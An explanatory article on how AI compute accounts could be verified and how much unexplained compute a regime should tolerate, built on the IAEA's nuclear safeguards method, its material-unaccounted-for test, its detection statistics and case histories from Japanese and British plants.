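# Tolerated discrepancy and detection probability in AI compute accounting

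## What a compute account is and why it never balances exactly

A compute account is a record of all the computing capacity an AI developer holds over some period and how each part of it is used. The capacity comes from thousands of AI chips in data centres and is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip available or running for one hour. Developers own several kinds of chip, so an account normally converts them all to a reference chip, such as Nvidia's H100. The operator is the company or state that holds the chips and fills in the account. The verifier is the body that checks it, which could be an auditing firm, a government agency or a rival state.

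Interest in compute accounts comes from proposals to limit the use of chips for research that makes AI more capable. There was little need for such accounts while AI companies could use their chips as they pleased.

### Research compute and the proposals of 2026

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) count four activities as research of this kind: experiments to improve algorithms and data, the generation and filtering of training data, training runs for more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these. Inference means running a trained model to get output from it. Answering a customer's question to a chatbot is external inference. When a company's own AI agents write and launch experiments, that is internal inference, and it counts as research even though the chips do much the same kind of work in both cases.

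The agents are the reason for the sudden attention. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. According to the statement, as reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz), the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and there is a real risk that capabilities then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories also pointed to the competitive pressure on every company and country. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and in September Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that developers must slow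 how fast they improve their models.

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reviewed the letter's claims and concluded that rapid progress towards automated research has empirical support, while the size of the danger and the merits of slowing down rest more on qualitative argument. It also called "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies. That criticism is fair, because the letter gives no figure for how much research is too much.

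Others have since offered figures. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would make companies devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research whose results they publish. In November, Larsen and Dean, who also publish with the group, instead modelled a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027. They roughly estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration as AI improves AI, by a year, but say they are not very confident in any given detail.

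A percentage rule can't be enforced unless someone can check the percentage. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) therefore makes a more modest proposal. Companies would regularly report how they divide their compute, and outside auditors would verify the reports, before anyone settles on a cap. Lifland argues that an operator can get around almost any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody monitors, so even a rule that doesn't mention compute, such as a compulsory delay before a company uses a new model internally, needs an account that covers all the chips.

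An account could track something other than chips, such as electricity, algorithms or data. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) considered these alternatives in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* but preferred chips, because electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms and data take up so little physical space that an inspector could hardly keep track of them.

### The account as an equation

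The basic idea is already in Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, a verifier confirms the registry, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Written out, the account is:

**capacity (chips × hours) = research + customer service + other declared uses + idle time + unexplained compute**

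Idle time covers chips that are switched off or not in use, such as spares waiting to replace failed ones and new racks not yet in service. Unexplained compute is what remains after the verifier subtracts every verified use, including idle time, from the measured capacity.

Take an invented operator with 10,000 H100s and an account that runs for two weeks, or 336 hours.

| Entry | GPU-hours | Share of capacity |
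|---|---|---|
| Capacity (10,000 × 336) | 3,360,000 | 100% |
| Research | 504,000 | 15% |
| Customer service | 2,352,000 | 70% |
| Other declared uses | 235,200 | 7% |
| Idle time | 235,200 | 7% |
| Unexplained compute | 33,600 | 1% |

The last line equals the output of 100 chips running for the whole fortnight. If the operator secretly spent all of it on research, the true research share was 16%, and under a 15% cap that is a violation. But the operator may have done nothing wrong. Chips fail halfway through a job, logs lose entries, conversion between chip types is approximate, and a verifier who works from power meters or random samples only ever has estimates. So the remainder is really the sum of two quantities:

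**unexplained compute = undeclared use + net measurement error**

The verifier sees only the total. Errors can also make the remainder negative, so an honest operator will sometimes appear to have used more compute in a period than it owns. Actual use can't exceed what the operator owns, but a negative remainder is an ordinary result of errors in the accounts. A remainder of exactly zero would be a coincidence or a sign that somebody had adjusted the accounts.

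The equation also fails to detect mislabeled use. Suppose the operator books 2,352,000 GPU-hours to customers but only 2,000,000 of them served customers. Every column still adds up, but 352,000 hours of research, ten times the visible discrepancy, are mislabeled as customer use. The books alone therefore prove little, and the verifier has to subtract *verified* uses.

A milder form of the problem involves no lying, only disagreement about how to classify a job. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to distinguish research that improves capabilities from everything else, and they concede that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification. Reclassifying a job as safety work moves its hours from one declared line to another but doesn't change the unexplained remainder, so no tolerance on the remainder, however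 strict, will settle the dispute.

### Where the discrepancy fits in the wider task

Baker and colleagues divide the whole job of verification in a way that keeps these problems apart. Their starting point is a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear material, and for AI compute it comes down to these questions:

- **Are the declared uses true, and do they comply?** An operator might describe a training run that never happened as described, or describe a real one honestly and hope that nobody notices it broke a rule.
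- **Are the known data centres fully accounted for?** An operator might run undeclared work on chips that the verifier knows about.
- **Are there hidden data centres?** An operator might keep chips somewhere the verifier has never heard of, in one place or scattered over many.

If the declared uses comply and there are no large undeclared uses, in known or hidden sites, then all large uses comply. The tolerated discrepancy is the largest amount of unexplained compute that a regime accepts without raising an alarm. It applies to the accounting of known data centres, which most of what follows is about.

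The other questions still limit what a tight tolerance can achieve. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so a regime's overall chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest check. Halving the tolerance inside known data centres does very little if the operator can put the same chips in an unmarked warehouse. The exception is a cheat who takes a little from each route, keeping every piece small enough to pass. To address this, they suggest a buffer, such as setting each check's threshold at half the amount that the regime as a whole aims to catch.

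They also restrict themselves to "large-scale" use, which they define loosely as thousands of high-end chips working for multiple months. One reason is that checking smaller uses would be more intrusive, because it would mean inspecting smaller computers. The other is that methods based on sampling and approximation may be unable to distinguish a small violation from noise.

The 100 chips in the example fall well below that scale, but 1% of a larger fleet may not. Baker and colleagues saw frontier development approaching fleets of 300,000 chips in early 2025. One percent of such a fleet is 3,000 chips, which would meet their definition of large-scale use after running around the clock for a few months. The choice between stating a tolerance as a share of capacity and stating it as an absolute amount therefore matters more as fleets grow.

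### False alarms and missed diversions

A verifier with a noisy remainder can raise a false alarm, accusing an operator who has diverted nothing, or miss a real diversion.

A shop till shows how the tolerated discrepancy affects the chance of detecting theft. The manager counts the drawer every evening, and because cashiers sometimes give the wrong change, an honest cashier's drawer is often a few dollars over or under. Suppose these errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $5. If the manager questions the cashier whenever the drawer is more than $5 short, she will question an honest cashier on about 16% of evenings and catch a cashier who pockets $10 about 84% of the time. If she raises the limit to $10 to avoid questioning honest cashiers so often, false alarms fall to about 2% of evenings, but the chance of catching the $10 theft also falls, to 50%.

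Every limit has this problem, because the results with and without a theft overlap, and moving the limit doesn't change that. Counting more precisely reduces the overlap. If the manager gets the standard deviation down to $2.50 and goes back to the $5 limit, the false alarm rate is about 2% and the chance of catching the theft is about 98%.

The compute account works the same way. Suppose the standard deviation of the error is 33,600 GPU-hours, 1% of the example operator's capacity, and the verifier raises an alarm above 67,200. An honest operator then sets off an alarm in about 2% of fortnights, or a little more often than once every two years. An operator who diverts 67,200 GPU-hours, the output of 200 chips in a fortnight, has an even chance of passing each check.

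### Four numbers, and who has set them

A regime has to choose four things before an alarm means anything:

1. the amount of undeclared compute it sets out to catch;
2. the probability with which it wants to catch that amount;
3. the time within which it wants to do so;
4. the rate of false alarms it will put up with.

For a single check with a given measurement error, the size of the diversion to be detected and the false-alarm rate together fix the probability of detection, so a verifier can't choose all three freely. To raise that probability from 50% to 98% without more false alarms, the verifier in the example must either halve the measurement error or accept 98% only for diversions of at least 134,400 GPU-hours. Time also matters, because undeclared research goes on producing results while the verifier collects more evidence. Nuclear inspectors have worked with stated values for amount,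 time, detection probability and false-alarm rate since the 1970s.

As of early December 2026, no law, treaty or company commitment appears to have fixed any of the four for compute, though the evidence is mostly American. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July, would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers, according to the summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), but these duties concern models and incidents rather than compute. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

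Anthropic's own draft bill sets its numerical thresholds in terms of harm. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's later principles for legislation, which include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems improve themselves. Such a limit would presumably need a compute account with a tolerance for discrepancies.

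The people who want such rules also write as though none yet exist. In mid-November, Westover and Sheffield wrote of restricting research compute "perhaps via legislation or voluntary commitments". In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, on the reallocation proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) advise companies to put disclosures first in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and later in a channel with real liability. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, says in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical verification tools aren't ready to deploy, and that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down.

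These numbers are not settled, and there are four views on how to choose them. The first is to follow the nuclear model by fixing a significant quantity of compute, the smallest hidden amount a regime aims to detect, and requiring measurements good enough to detect it. The second is to accept a stated percentage of error in every account and design the cap with that error in mind. The third is to put less weight on making the account balance and rely on random recomputation, which means re-running a random sample of declared computations to see whether they give the recorded outputs. The fourth is that the tolerance is a political decision that no calculation can settle, because it depends on how much risk governments will accept and how much inspection operators will put up with.

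## How nuclear safeguards decide how much missing material to catch

The nuclear model comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all the nuclear material in their civilian industries. Specialists call the system of declarations, measurements and inspections "safeguards". Safeguards now cover about 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

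The treaty gives no figure for how much missing material matters. A committee of IAEA member states negotiated a model inspection agreement between April 1970 and March 1971 (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, 2019). The IAEA published it as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), and the core of the method is in three of its paragraphs. Paragraph 28 gives the objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", along with deterrence through the risk of early detection. Paragraph 29 makes accountancy the most important measure, complemented by containment and surveillance, such as seals and cameras. Under paragraph 30, the inspectors' technical conclusion for each accounting area is the amount of material unaccounted for (MUF) over a stated period and the limits of accuracy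 of that amount.

None of these paragraphs gives a number for "significant" or "timely". The agency and its advisers supplied the numbers. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, says an advisory group set the detection probability at 90 to 95% and the false-alarm rate at 5% in the 1970s (Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*).

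### Amounts and deadlines

The IAEA's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This amount includes an allowance for unavoidable losses in conversion and manufacturing. It is different from a critical mass, which is the amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

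| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium (with less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

Plutonium, uranium-233 and highly enriched uranium are direct-use materials, which can be made into a bomb without further enrichment or use of a reactor. Low-enriched uranium and thorium need one of those steps first, so the IAEA calls them indirect-use materials and allows larger amounts.

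The deadlines come from conversion times. A conversion time is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal components of a bomb. The estimates assume that the state has already built every plant it needs, rehearsed the process with substitute materials and finished the non-nuclear parts. In the 2001 edition of the *Glossary*, the IAEA reasoned that the time allowed for detection should then roughly match the conversion time, and listed these timeliness goals:

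| Form of the material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | one month |
| The same materials as oxides, other compounds, fresh mixed fuel or scrap | 1–3 weeks | one month |
| The same materials inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | three months |
| Uranium below 20%, thorium | 3–12 months | one year |

For metal, the one-month goal only loosely matches the conversion time. An inspector who exactly met the goal could arrive about three weeks after the state had finished the components. The conversion time leaves out transport and bomb assembly, which narrows the gap, but the agency doesn't say by how much.

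The IAEA also distinguishes between abrupt and protracted diversion. In an abrupt diversion, the state takes a significant quantity at once, and inspectors look for this with interim visits timed to fit the goals above. In a protracted diversion, it takes small portions over a whole accounting period, usually a year, and inspectors depend much more on the balance at the end. Both goals apply to one facility at a time, so a state with several plants could take 5 kg of plutonium from each and stay below 8 kg at every plant. The same loophole led Baker and colleagues to suggest a buffer for compute.

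### The test for missing material

An inspector compares what the books say should be in the plant with what is physically there:

**MUF = opening stock + inputs − outputs − closing stock**

Say a plant opens the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finds 130 kg at the closing stocktake. It should have had 150 kg, so MUF is 20 kg, or two and a half significant quantities.

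Whether that is alarming depends on the type of plant. Where the material consists of items such as fuel assemblies, inspectors can count them, and the IAEA expects a MUF of exactly zero. Any other result means a mistake or something worse. Where plants handle plutonium in bulk, as powder or solution, nobody can count it. Operators weigh containers, take samples and measure concentrations, all with some error, and the IAEA expects MUF to differ from zero. (GPU-hours are closer to the bulk case, even though an inspector can count the chips.)

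The standard deviation of MUF, or sigma, combines the errors in all four terms. If the errors are independent, their variances add:

**σ² = σ²(opening stock) + σ²(inputs) + σ²(outputs) + σ²(closing stock)**

But the errors within each term often aren't independent. Suppose the 8,000 kg arrives in 100 batches of 80 kg, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 1%, or 0.8 kg. If every batch has its own random error, the errors mostly cancel and the standard deviation of the total is only 8 kg (0.8 × √100). If all the errors come from one badly calibrated instrument, every measurement is off in the same direction and the standard deviation of the total is 80 kg. Repeating the measurement doesn't reduce this systematic error, so it tends to account for most of the uncertainty in the balance at large plants.

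If an honest plant's MUF follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, it will exceed 1.645σ in 5% of balances. An inspector who wants to limit false alarms to that rate therefore sets the alarm threshold at 1.645σ.

If the operator removes an amount L, the distribution keeps its shape but its centre moves from zero to L. The chance of an alarm becomes

**detection probability = Φ(L/σ − 1.645)**

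where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For 90% detection, the expression in the brackets has to reach 1.282, so L must be (1.645 + 1.282)σ, or about 2.93σ. For 95% it must be 2 × 1.645σ, or 3.29σ.

| False-alarm probability | Alarm threshold | Loss caught 90% of the time | Loss caught 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645σ | 2.93σ | 3.29σ |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 3.61σ | 3.97σ |

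In 2001 the IAEA described false-alarm rates as usually 5% or less. The 2022 edition of the *Glossary* uses 1% as its example. Lowering the rate from 5% to 1% means fewer false alarms for honest operators, but it raises the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect by almost a quarter. Both editions also allow for detection probabilities other than 90%. In 2001 the agency called 90% the "high" level and 20% the "low" one, and it has since added a "medium" level of 50%.

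### When the books are false

The MUF test only catches an operator who lets the loss show up in the accounts. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF". The books are truthful, and the operator hopes that measurement error will hide the loss. An operator can also take material and leave the books unchanged, so that they list plutonium that is no longer there and the balance shows nothing missing. Inspectors can find this loss only by measuring what is in the containers. A compute operator who books research as customer service does something similar.

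Inspectors don't measure them all. They draw a random sample, whose size comes from the formula

**n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))**

where N is the number of containers, β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion and d is the number of containers that the operator would have to empty to get one significant quantity. Take a store of 400 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. Four cans make 8 kg, so d is 4. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one empty can, inspectors must check 176 cans. For a 50% chance they need 64, and for 20% only 22.

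An operator could instead take 100 grams from each of 80 cans. The sample would almost certainly include several of those cans, but the instrument would have to detect a shortfall of only 5% in a can. Inspectors therefore use quick, crude checks on part of the sample to find empty containers, and slower, more precise checks on the rest to find small shortfalls. The actual detection probability is the chance of picking a bad can multiplied by the chance of recognising it, so the IAEA cautions that a nominal 90% may be lower in practice.

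An operator can also adjust MUF to a convenient value through entries such as measured discards, transfers to waste and nuclear losses. The agency calls these entries "MUF tuners", and they can conceal a diversion unless inspectors verify them.

### What an annual balance can detect at a large plant

Reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium, are the hardest case for accountancy. The plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8 tonnes of plutonium. In 1990, the IAEA expected an uncertainty of 1% for a balance at such a plant. According to Lyman, the figure was still 1% in 2001.

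With sigma at 1% of 8 tonnes, or 80 kg, the alarm threshold is 132 kg. An annual balance then has a 90% chance of detecting a loss of 234 kg (29 significant quantities) and a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 263 kg (33 significant quantities).

The test is nearly useless for detecting a loss of 8 kg, the amount the system officially aims to catch. It would raise an alarm in about 6% of such cases, compared with 5% if nothing were missing. An honest plant would show a shortfall of more than 8 kg in 46% of years. Changing the alarm threshold doesn't fix this. If inspectors raised an alarm at any shortfall, they would accuse an honest operator in half of all years and still miss 46% of 8 kg diversions. To detect 8 kg with 90% probability at a 5% false-alarm rate, they would have to measure about thirty times more precisely, with a sigma of 2.7 kg.

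Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this argument in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington. By Lyman's account, Miller put the detectable loss at Rokkasho at 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities. This is 3.29 sigma for a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes, which agrees with the calculation above. On Miller's figures, the alarm would sound at a measured shortfall of 123 kg, and a true loss of 246 kg would trigger it 95% of the time. Lyman describes the 246 kg slightly inaccurately, as the amount a diversion must exceed before inspectors can be 95% certain that one has happened.

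Not everyone shared Miller's pessimism. In July 1990 a newsletter of the American Physical Society, APS (1990), carried a symposium paper by J. E. Lovett titled "International Safeguards for Reprocessing Can be Effective". But the IAEA had accepted that it couldn't meet the 8 kg goal at such plants. For a time it used a looser target, the accountancy verification goal, based on what measurements could realistically detect. This goal was 3.29 times the measurement uncertainty times the throughput. So the nuclear system once had both a fixed quantity based on how much material is dangerous and a tolerance based on measurement error, which are two of the approaches now available for compute.

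The looser target doesn't appear in the revised inspection criteria of 1991. Some observers saw its removal as a tightening of standards, while Lyman suspects that it also hid an embarrassingly poor capability. Dropping the target did not change sigma.

A plant can shrink sigma by closing the balance more often. A weekly balance would cover about 154 kg of plutonium, and 1% of that is 1.5 kg. The loss detectable with 90% probability would then be about 4.5 kg, ignoring the error in measuring material still in the pipes and tanks. Miller made the same point about abrupt diversions. But it takes about a week to shut down, clean out and measure a large plant, so a weekly stocktake would leave no time to run it. Operators instead estimate the material in process while the plant is running, a method called near-real-time accountancy. More frequent tests also create more chances for a false alarm,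 and a thief who takes material slowly enough can stay below each weekly threshold.

### The record at Tokai, Thorp and Rokkasho

These calculations assume well-behaved errors. Real plants have been messier, and Lyman's paper collects several cases.

A factory at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo, began making mixed plutonium and uranium fuel in 1988. Plutonium powder stuck to the equipment and collected in cracks, and by 1994 the material unaccounted for (MUF) had grown to about 69 kg. The operator, PNC, had installed a detector to measure the powder in place, but its overall uncertainty was about 15%, or 10 kg out of 69 kg. Even if all the plutonium seemed to be in the equipment, an error that size could hide the loss of a significant quantity (8 kg). The IAEA wanted PNC to cut open the sealed boxes and measure the powder directly. PNC agreed only after the Nuclear Control Institute made the discrepancy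 public in 1994. The clean-up and new equipment cost $100 million. In November 1996 PNC announced that it had reduced MUF to less than 10 kg, which doesn't by itself rule out a missing 8 kg.

According to press reports, the site also held fuel scrap containing 100 to 150 kg of plutonium. Impurities disturbed the measurements, which were precise only to within 10 to 50%, compared with an international standard of 4%. Even at 10%, sigma for 150 kg is 15 kg, so a loss must reach 49 kg to have a 95% chance of detection, which agrees with Lyman's figure of "over six" significant quantities.

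The nearby reprocessing plant had a larger discrepancy. In January 2003 Japan admitted that since 1977 the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than reactors estimated they had sent it. This is a shipper-receiver difference, not MUF, because it compares the reactors' estimates with the plant's measurements. A few months later Japan explained most of it: 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 12 kg had stayed in the metal casings of the fuel, and 29 kg had decayed into americium, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman questions how anyone could know these figures so precisely, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste.

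The 206 kg was nearly 3% of all the plutonium that the plant had supposedly handled, which implies a total of about 7 tonnes. The remaining 59 kg is less than 1% of that total. An operator can therefore roughly meet the 1% standard over a plant's lifetime and still be unable to account for seven significant quantities. CNIC's *Data*, a page on Japan's plutonium stocks from the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, similarly warns that annual MUF may be below a significant quantity while the sum over several years exceeds it.

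At a fixed percentage error, the detectable loss grows with the amount of material processed. According to CNIC, Tokai separated 259 kg of plutonium in 2004. At 1% uncertainty, sigma for that amount is 2.6 kg and the detectable loss is 7.6 kg, just under one significant quantity. CNIC expected Rokkasho to separate about 3.5 tonnes during its active tests alone. In a single balance at the same percentage error, the detectable loss would be about 102 kg. The Japanese government answers such comparisons by noting that inspectors also have seals and surveillance. That is a fair reply, since a camera may catch someone removing a container whose contents are too small to distinguish from measurement error. But the 2001 *Glossary* gives numerical detection probabilities only for accountancy, so it is difficult to say how likely cameras are to catch a loss that accountancy misses.

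Lyman doubted that these measures close enough of the gap. Rokkasho's safeguards had been in development since the early 1990s and were the best available, yet in 2005 he could find no report claiming that the system would meet the IAEA's detection goals. The inspectors had to share an analytical laboratory with the operator. The system's designers named open cooperation between the agency, the state and the operator as the most important reason for its success, but a verifier can't count on that from a state that means to cheat.

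The British plant at Thorp provides a rare example of a large, real loss. In 2005 its operator discovered that a broken pipe had leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium into the building. Nobody had stolen anything or tried to hide the loss. The operator and European inspectors had described the plant's near-real-time accountancy as "fully operational". The accountants noticed the loss before any safety instrument did, but only eight months after the leak began, whereas the deadline for detecting a missing 8 kg was one month.

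None of these cases revealed a diversion, but they show that an alarm, or a discrepancy large enough to deserve one, may start a dispute that lasts for years. Under paragraph 19 of the model agreement, the IAEA's governing board can act without proof of diversion if the agency is "not able to verify" that none has occurred. Lyman complains that the agency has been reluctant to use this power and has let anomalies drag on.

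### Whether 8 kilograms is too much

Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, have argued that a competent designer needs far less plutonium for a weapon than the IAEA assumes. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* calls for cutting the IAEA's figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kg and 3 kg.

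The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary (Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). Moore nevertheless warns against reading too much into the significant quantity. He treats it as a planning tool that the IAEA uses to decide what to inspect and how often. He was responding to Lyman, who had written that people commonly understand it as the approximate amount needed for one Nagasaki-like bomb. Moore rejects that reading, as well as others' description of it as the minimum amount for a bomb. He estimates that if the IAEA lowered the plutonium figure to 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and member states already give it too little money.

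Inspection costs would rise, but the doubling doesn't follow from the IAEA's method. The timeliness goals depend on conversion times, which are the same whether the target is 8 kg or 4 kg. A lower target directly increases how much inspectors have to check on each visit. In the store of 400 cans, a 4 kg target means the operator needs to empty only two cans, so the sample needed for a 90% chance of finding one grows from 176 to 274, an increase of 56%. With a 1 kg target it grows to 360.

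At a plant like Rokkasho, by contrast, a smaller significant quantity would barely change what the annual balance can detect. The detectable loss would still be 234 kg, which is about 30 times the current target and would be more than 200 times a target of 1 kg. So the dispute matters most for stores and small plants, where inspectors could meet a stricter goal.

Moore accepts that there is arguably a "hole" in the system if a state can divert enough for a weapon without crossing the 8 kg line, and that the agency should keep reviewing the risk. He disagrees with the critics mainly about what the number is for. They want it to mark the point where danger begins, while he thinks it must also be a goal that the agency has the resources to inspect for.

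Lyman also thinks that 90 to 95% detection with 5% false alarms is too lax after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He compares safeguards to airport security, where people accept occasional false alarms for safety. The comparison makes stricter thresholds look easier to accept than they are, because a false alarm at an airport usually means a few minutes' delay and a bag search, while the dispute at the Tokai fuel factory took more than two years to resolve after it became public. His argument is stronger when applied to terrorists, who might want only one or two bombs and would not care about diplomatic pressure once they had the material. Even so, his conclusion that there must be "zero tolerance" for diversion can't serve as an alarm threshold at a plant with a sigma of 80 kg. It works better as an argument against building such plants, which is roughly how he uses it.

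### Iraq and the limits of precise accounts

Everything so far concerns material that a state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had been running a major secret nuclear weapons programme. Measuring the declared material more accurately would not have exposed it, because that work was outside the accounts.

The IAEA already recognised the possibility of a hidden programme in the early 1980s. It wrote in a booklet that inspections should make diversion so risky that a state bent on getting weapons would prefer another path. The state could leave the treaty openly, which would at least alert other countries, or build a separate fuel cycle outside safeguards, which the agency noted would breach the treaty. By then the agency had reported finding no diversion in twenty years of inspections, but a clean record at declared sites couldn't rule out a hidden programme.

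The IAEA arguably already had the legal authority to look for undeclared material, since the model agreement covers *all* nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, but in practice inspectors had concentrated on declared facilities. The agency now reaffirmed that safeguards applied to undeclared material and that it could demand special inspections outside those facilities. In 1993 it began Programme 93+2, a set of reforms meant to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. Some measures needed no new powers. For example, inspectors could wipe surfaces with cotton cloths at places they already visited, and laboratories could search the cloths for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium that didn't fit the declared work.

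Other measures required further agreement from states. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, under which a state reports on more of its nuclear activities, including uranium mines and certain exports, and gives inspectors access to more places. If a state has accepted the protocol and the agency finds no sign of diversion or hidden activity, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999.

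From the early 2000s the agency also began to plan inspections around the state as a whole. Its analysts map the plausible routes by which a particular country could obtain one significant quantity in metal form. A state might divert declared spent fuel, reprocess it secretly at a declared plant and convert the plutonium to metal at a hidden site. Inspectors then have several chances to catch the same scheme. In a hypothetical case where each of the three steps had an independent 50% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one would be 87.5%. The chance would be lower if the hidden steps left few traces or if the state picked a route with fewer steps.

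These reforms also changed how the IAEA treats declared material. In states with the broader conclusion, it may reduce inspections at some facilities and extend the timeliness goals, on the reasoning that diverted plutonium is less useful to a state that has no secret plant to process it. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) consider the changes since 1991 the most significant in the history of safeguards and think they made the system much more effective. Lyman feared that they would distract the agency from basic accountancy, and noted that its head of safeguards had conceded that the protocol could not guarantee that inspectors would find every hidden site. In a document on the state-level approach, the IAEA (2014) insisted that accountancy would "remain at the core" of its work.

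Accountancy is still the part with an explicit error calculation. For the broader conclusion, the agency judges whether anything in all the information it has raises a concern. It doesn't calculate a sigma for hidden sites it may have missed, so the MUF test's 90% and 5% have no direct equivalent there.

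## The case for fixing a significant quantity of compute

A verifier who copies the nuclear model first defines the smallest hidden use of compute that matters, then chooses a target probability of detecting a use of that size, and finally calculates how many checks are needed to reach that probability.

Fixing the quantity first keeps the target independent of the quality of the instruments. If a regime tolerates whatever its meters can't resolve, an operator with thirty times as many chips can hide thirty times as much research, which is just as dangerous in a larger fleet. A fixed quantity is the same for every operator. It also makes it possible to see when a regime falls short of its target. The annual balance at Rokkasho could never have revealed a loss of 8 kg of plutonium, but Miller and Lyman could calculate how far short it fell because the IAEA had committed to a number.

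Inspectors can make spot checks, which can find a hidden use of compute that is far too small to show up in the balance. If the balance were the only way to detect a breach, they could not enforce a fixed quantity.

### How many checks are enough

Suppose a fraction f of the items in a fleet is in breach. An item might be a chip, a server or one hour of a chip's activity. An item picked at random is clean with probability 1 − f. If the verifier picks n items independently, they are all clean with probability (1 − f)^n, so

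**detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)^n**

Solving for n gives the number of checks needed for a detection probability p:

**n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)**

When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, a 95% chance of detection takes roughly 3/f checks.

| Fraction in breach | Checks for 90% detection | Checks for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
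| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 |

The size of the fleet doesn't appear in the formula. About 300 checks will find a 1% breach among 10,000 chips or among 300,000. (The IAEA's formula for cans of plutonium is the same calculation, adjusted for a store so small that the sample uses up a good part of it.)

If the verifier fixes the significant quantity in absolute terms, the number of checks needed depends on fleet size. A hundred hidden chips are 1% of a 10,000-chip fleet, and 299 checks are enough. In a fleet of 300,000 they are 0.033%, and the verifier needs about 9,000 checks. Holding all operators to the same absolute quantity therefore means inspecting the large ones much more heavily. That seems right if the danger depends on the absolute amount of hidden compute, but someone has to pay for the extra inspections.

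As with the cans of plutonium, an inspector may check a bad item and fail to recognise it. If the inspector recognises only half of the bad items, f becomes f/2 and the 299 checks become 598. False alarms add up too. If each check of a clean chip has a 0.1% chance of looking suspicious, an honest operator who undergoes 299 checks has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep that chance to 5%, the error rate per check must be below about 0.02%.

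### Shavit's proposal for sampling chips

This approach to AI chips goes back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind, and the breach Shavit had in mind was a large training run that violates an agreed rule. The scheme has three parts:

1. The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, occasionally saves a snapshot of the neural network weights in memory. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. An inspector can retrieve the snapshot later.
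2. The operator keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced the weights in the snapshots.
3. Governments track chips through the supply chain, so that nobody can build up a large stock outside the system.

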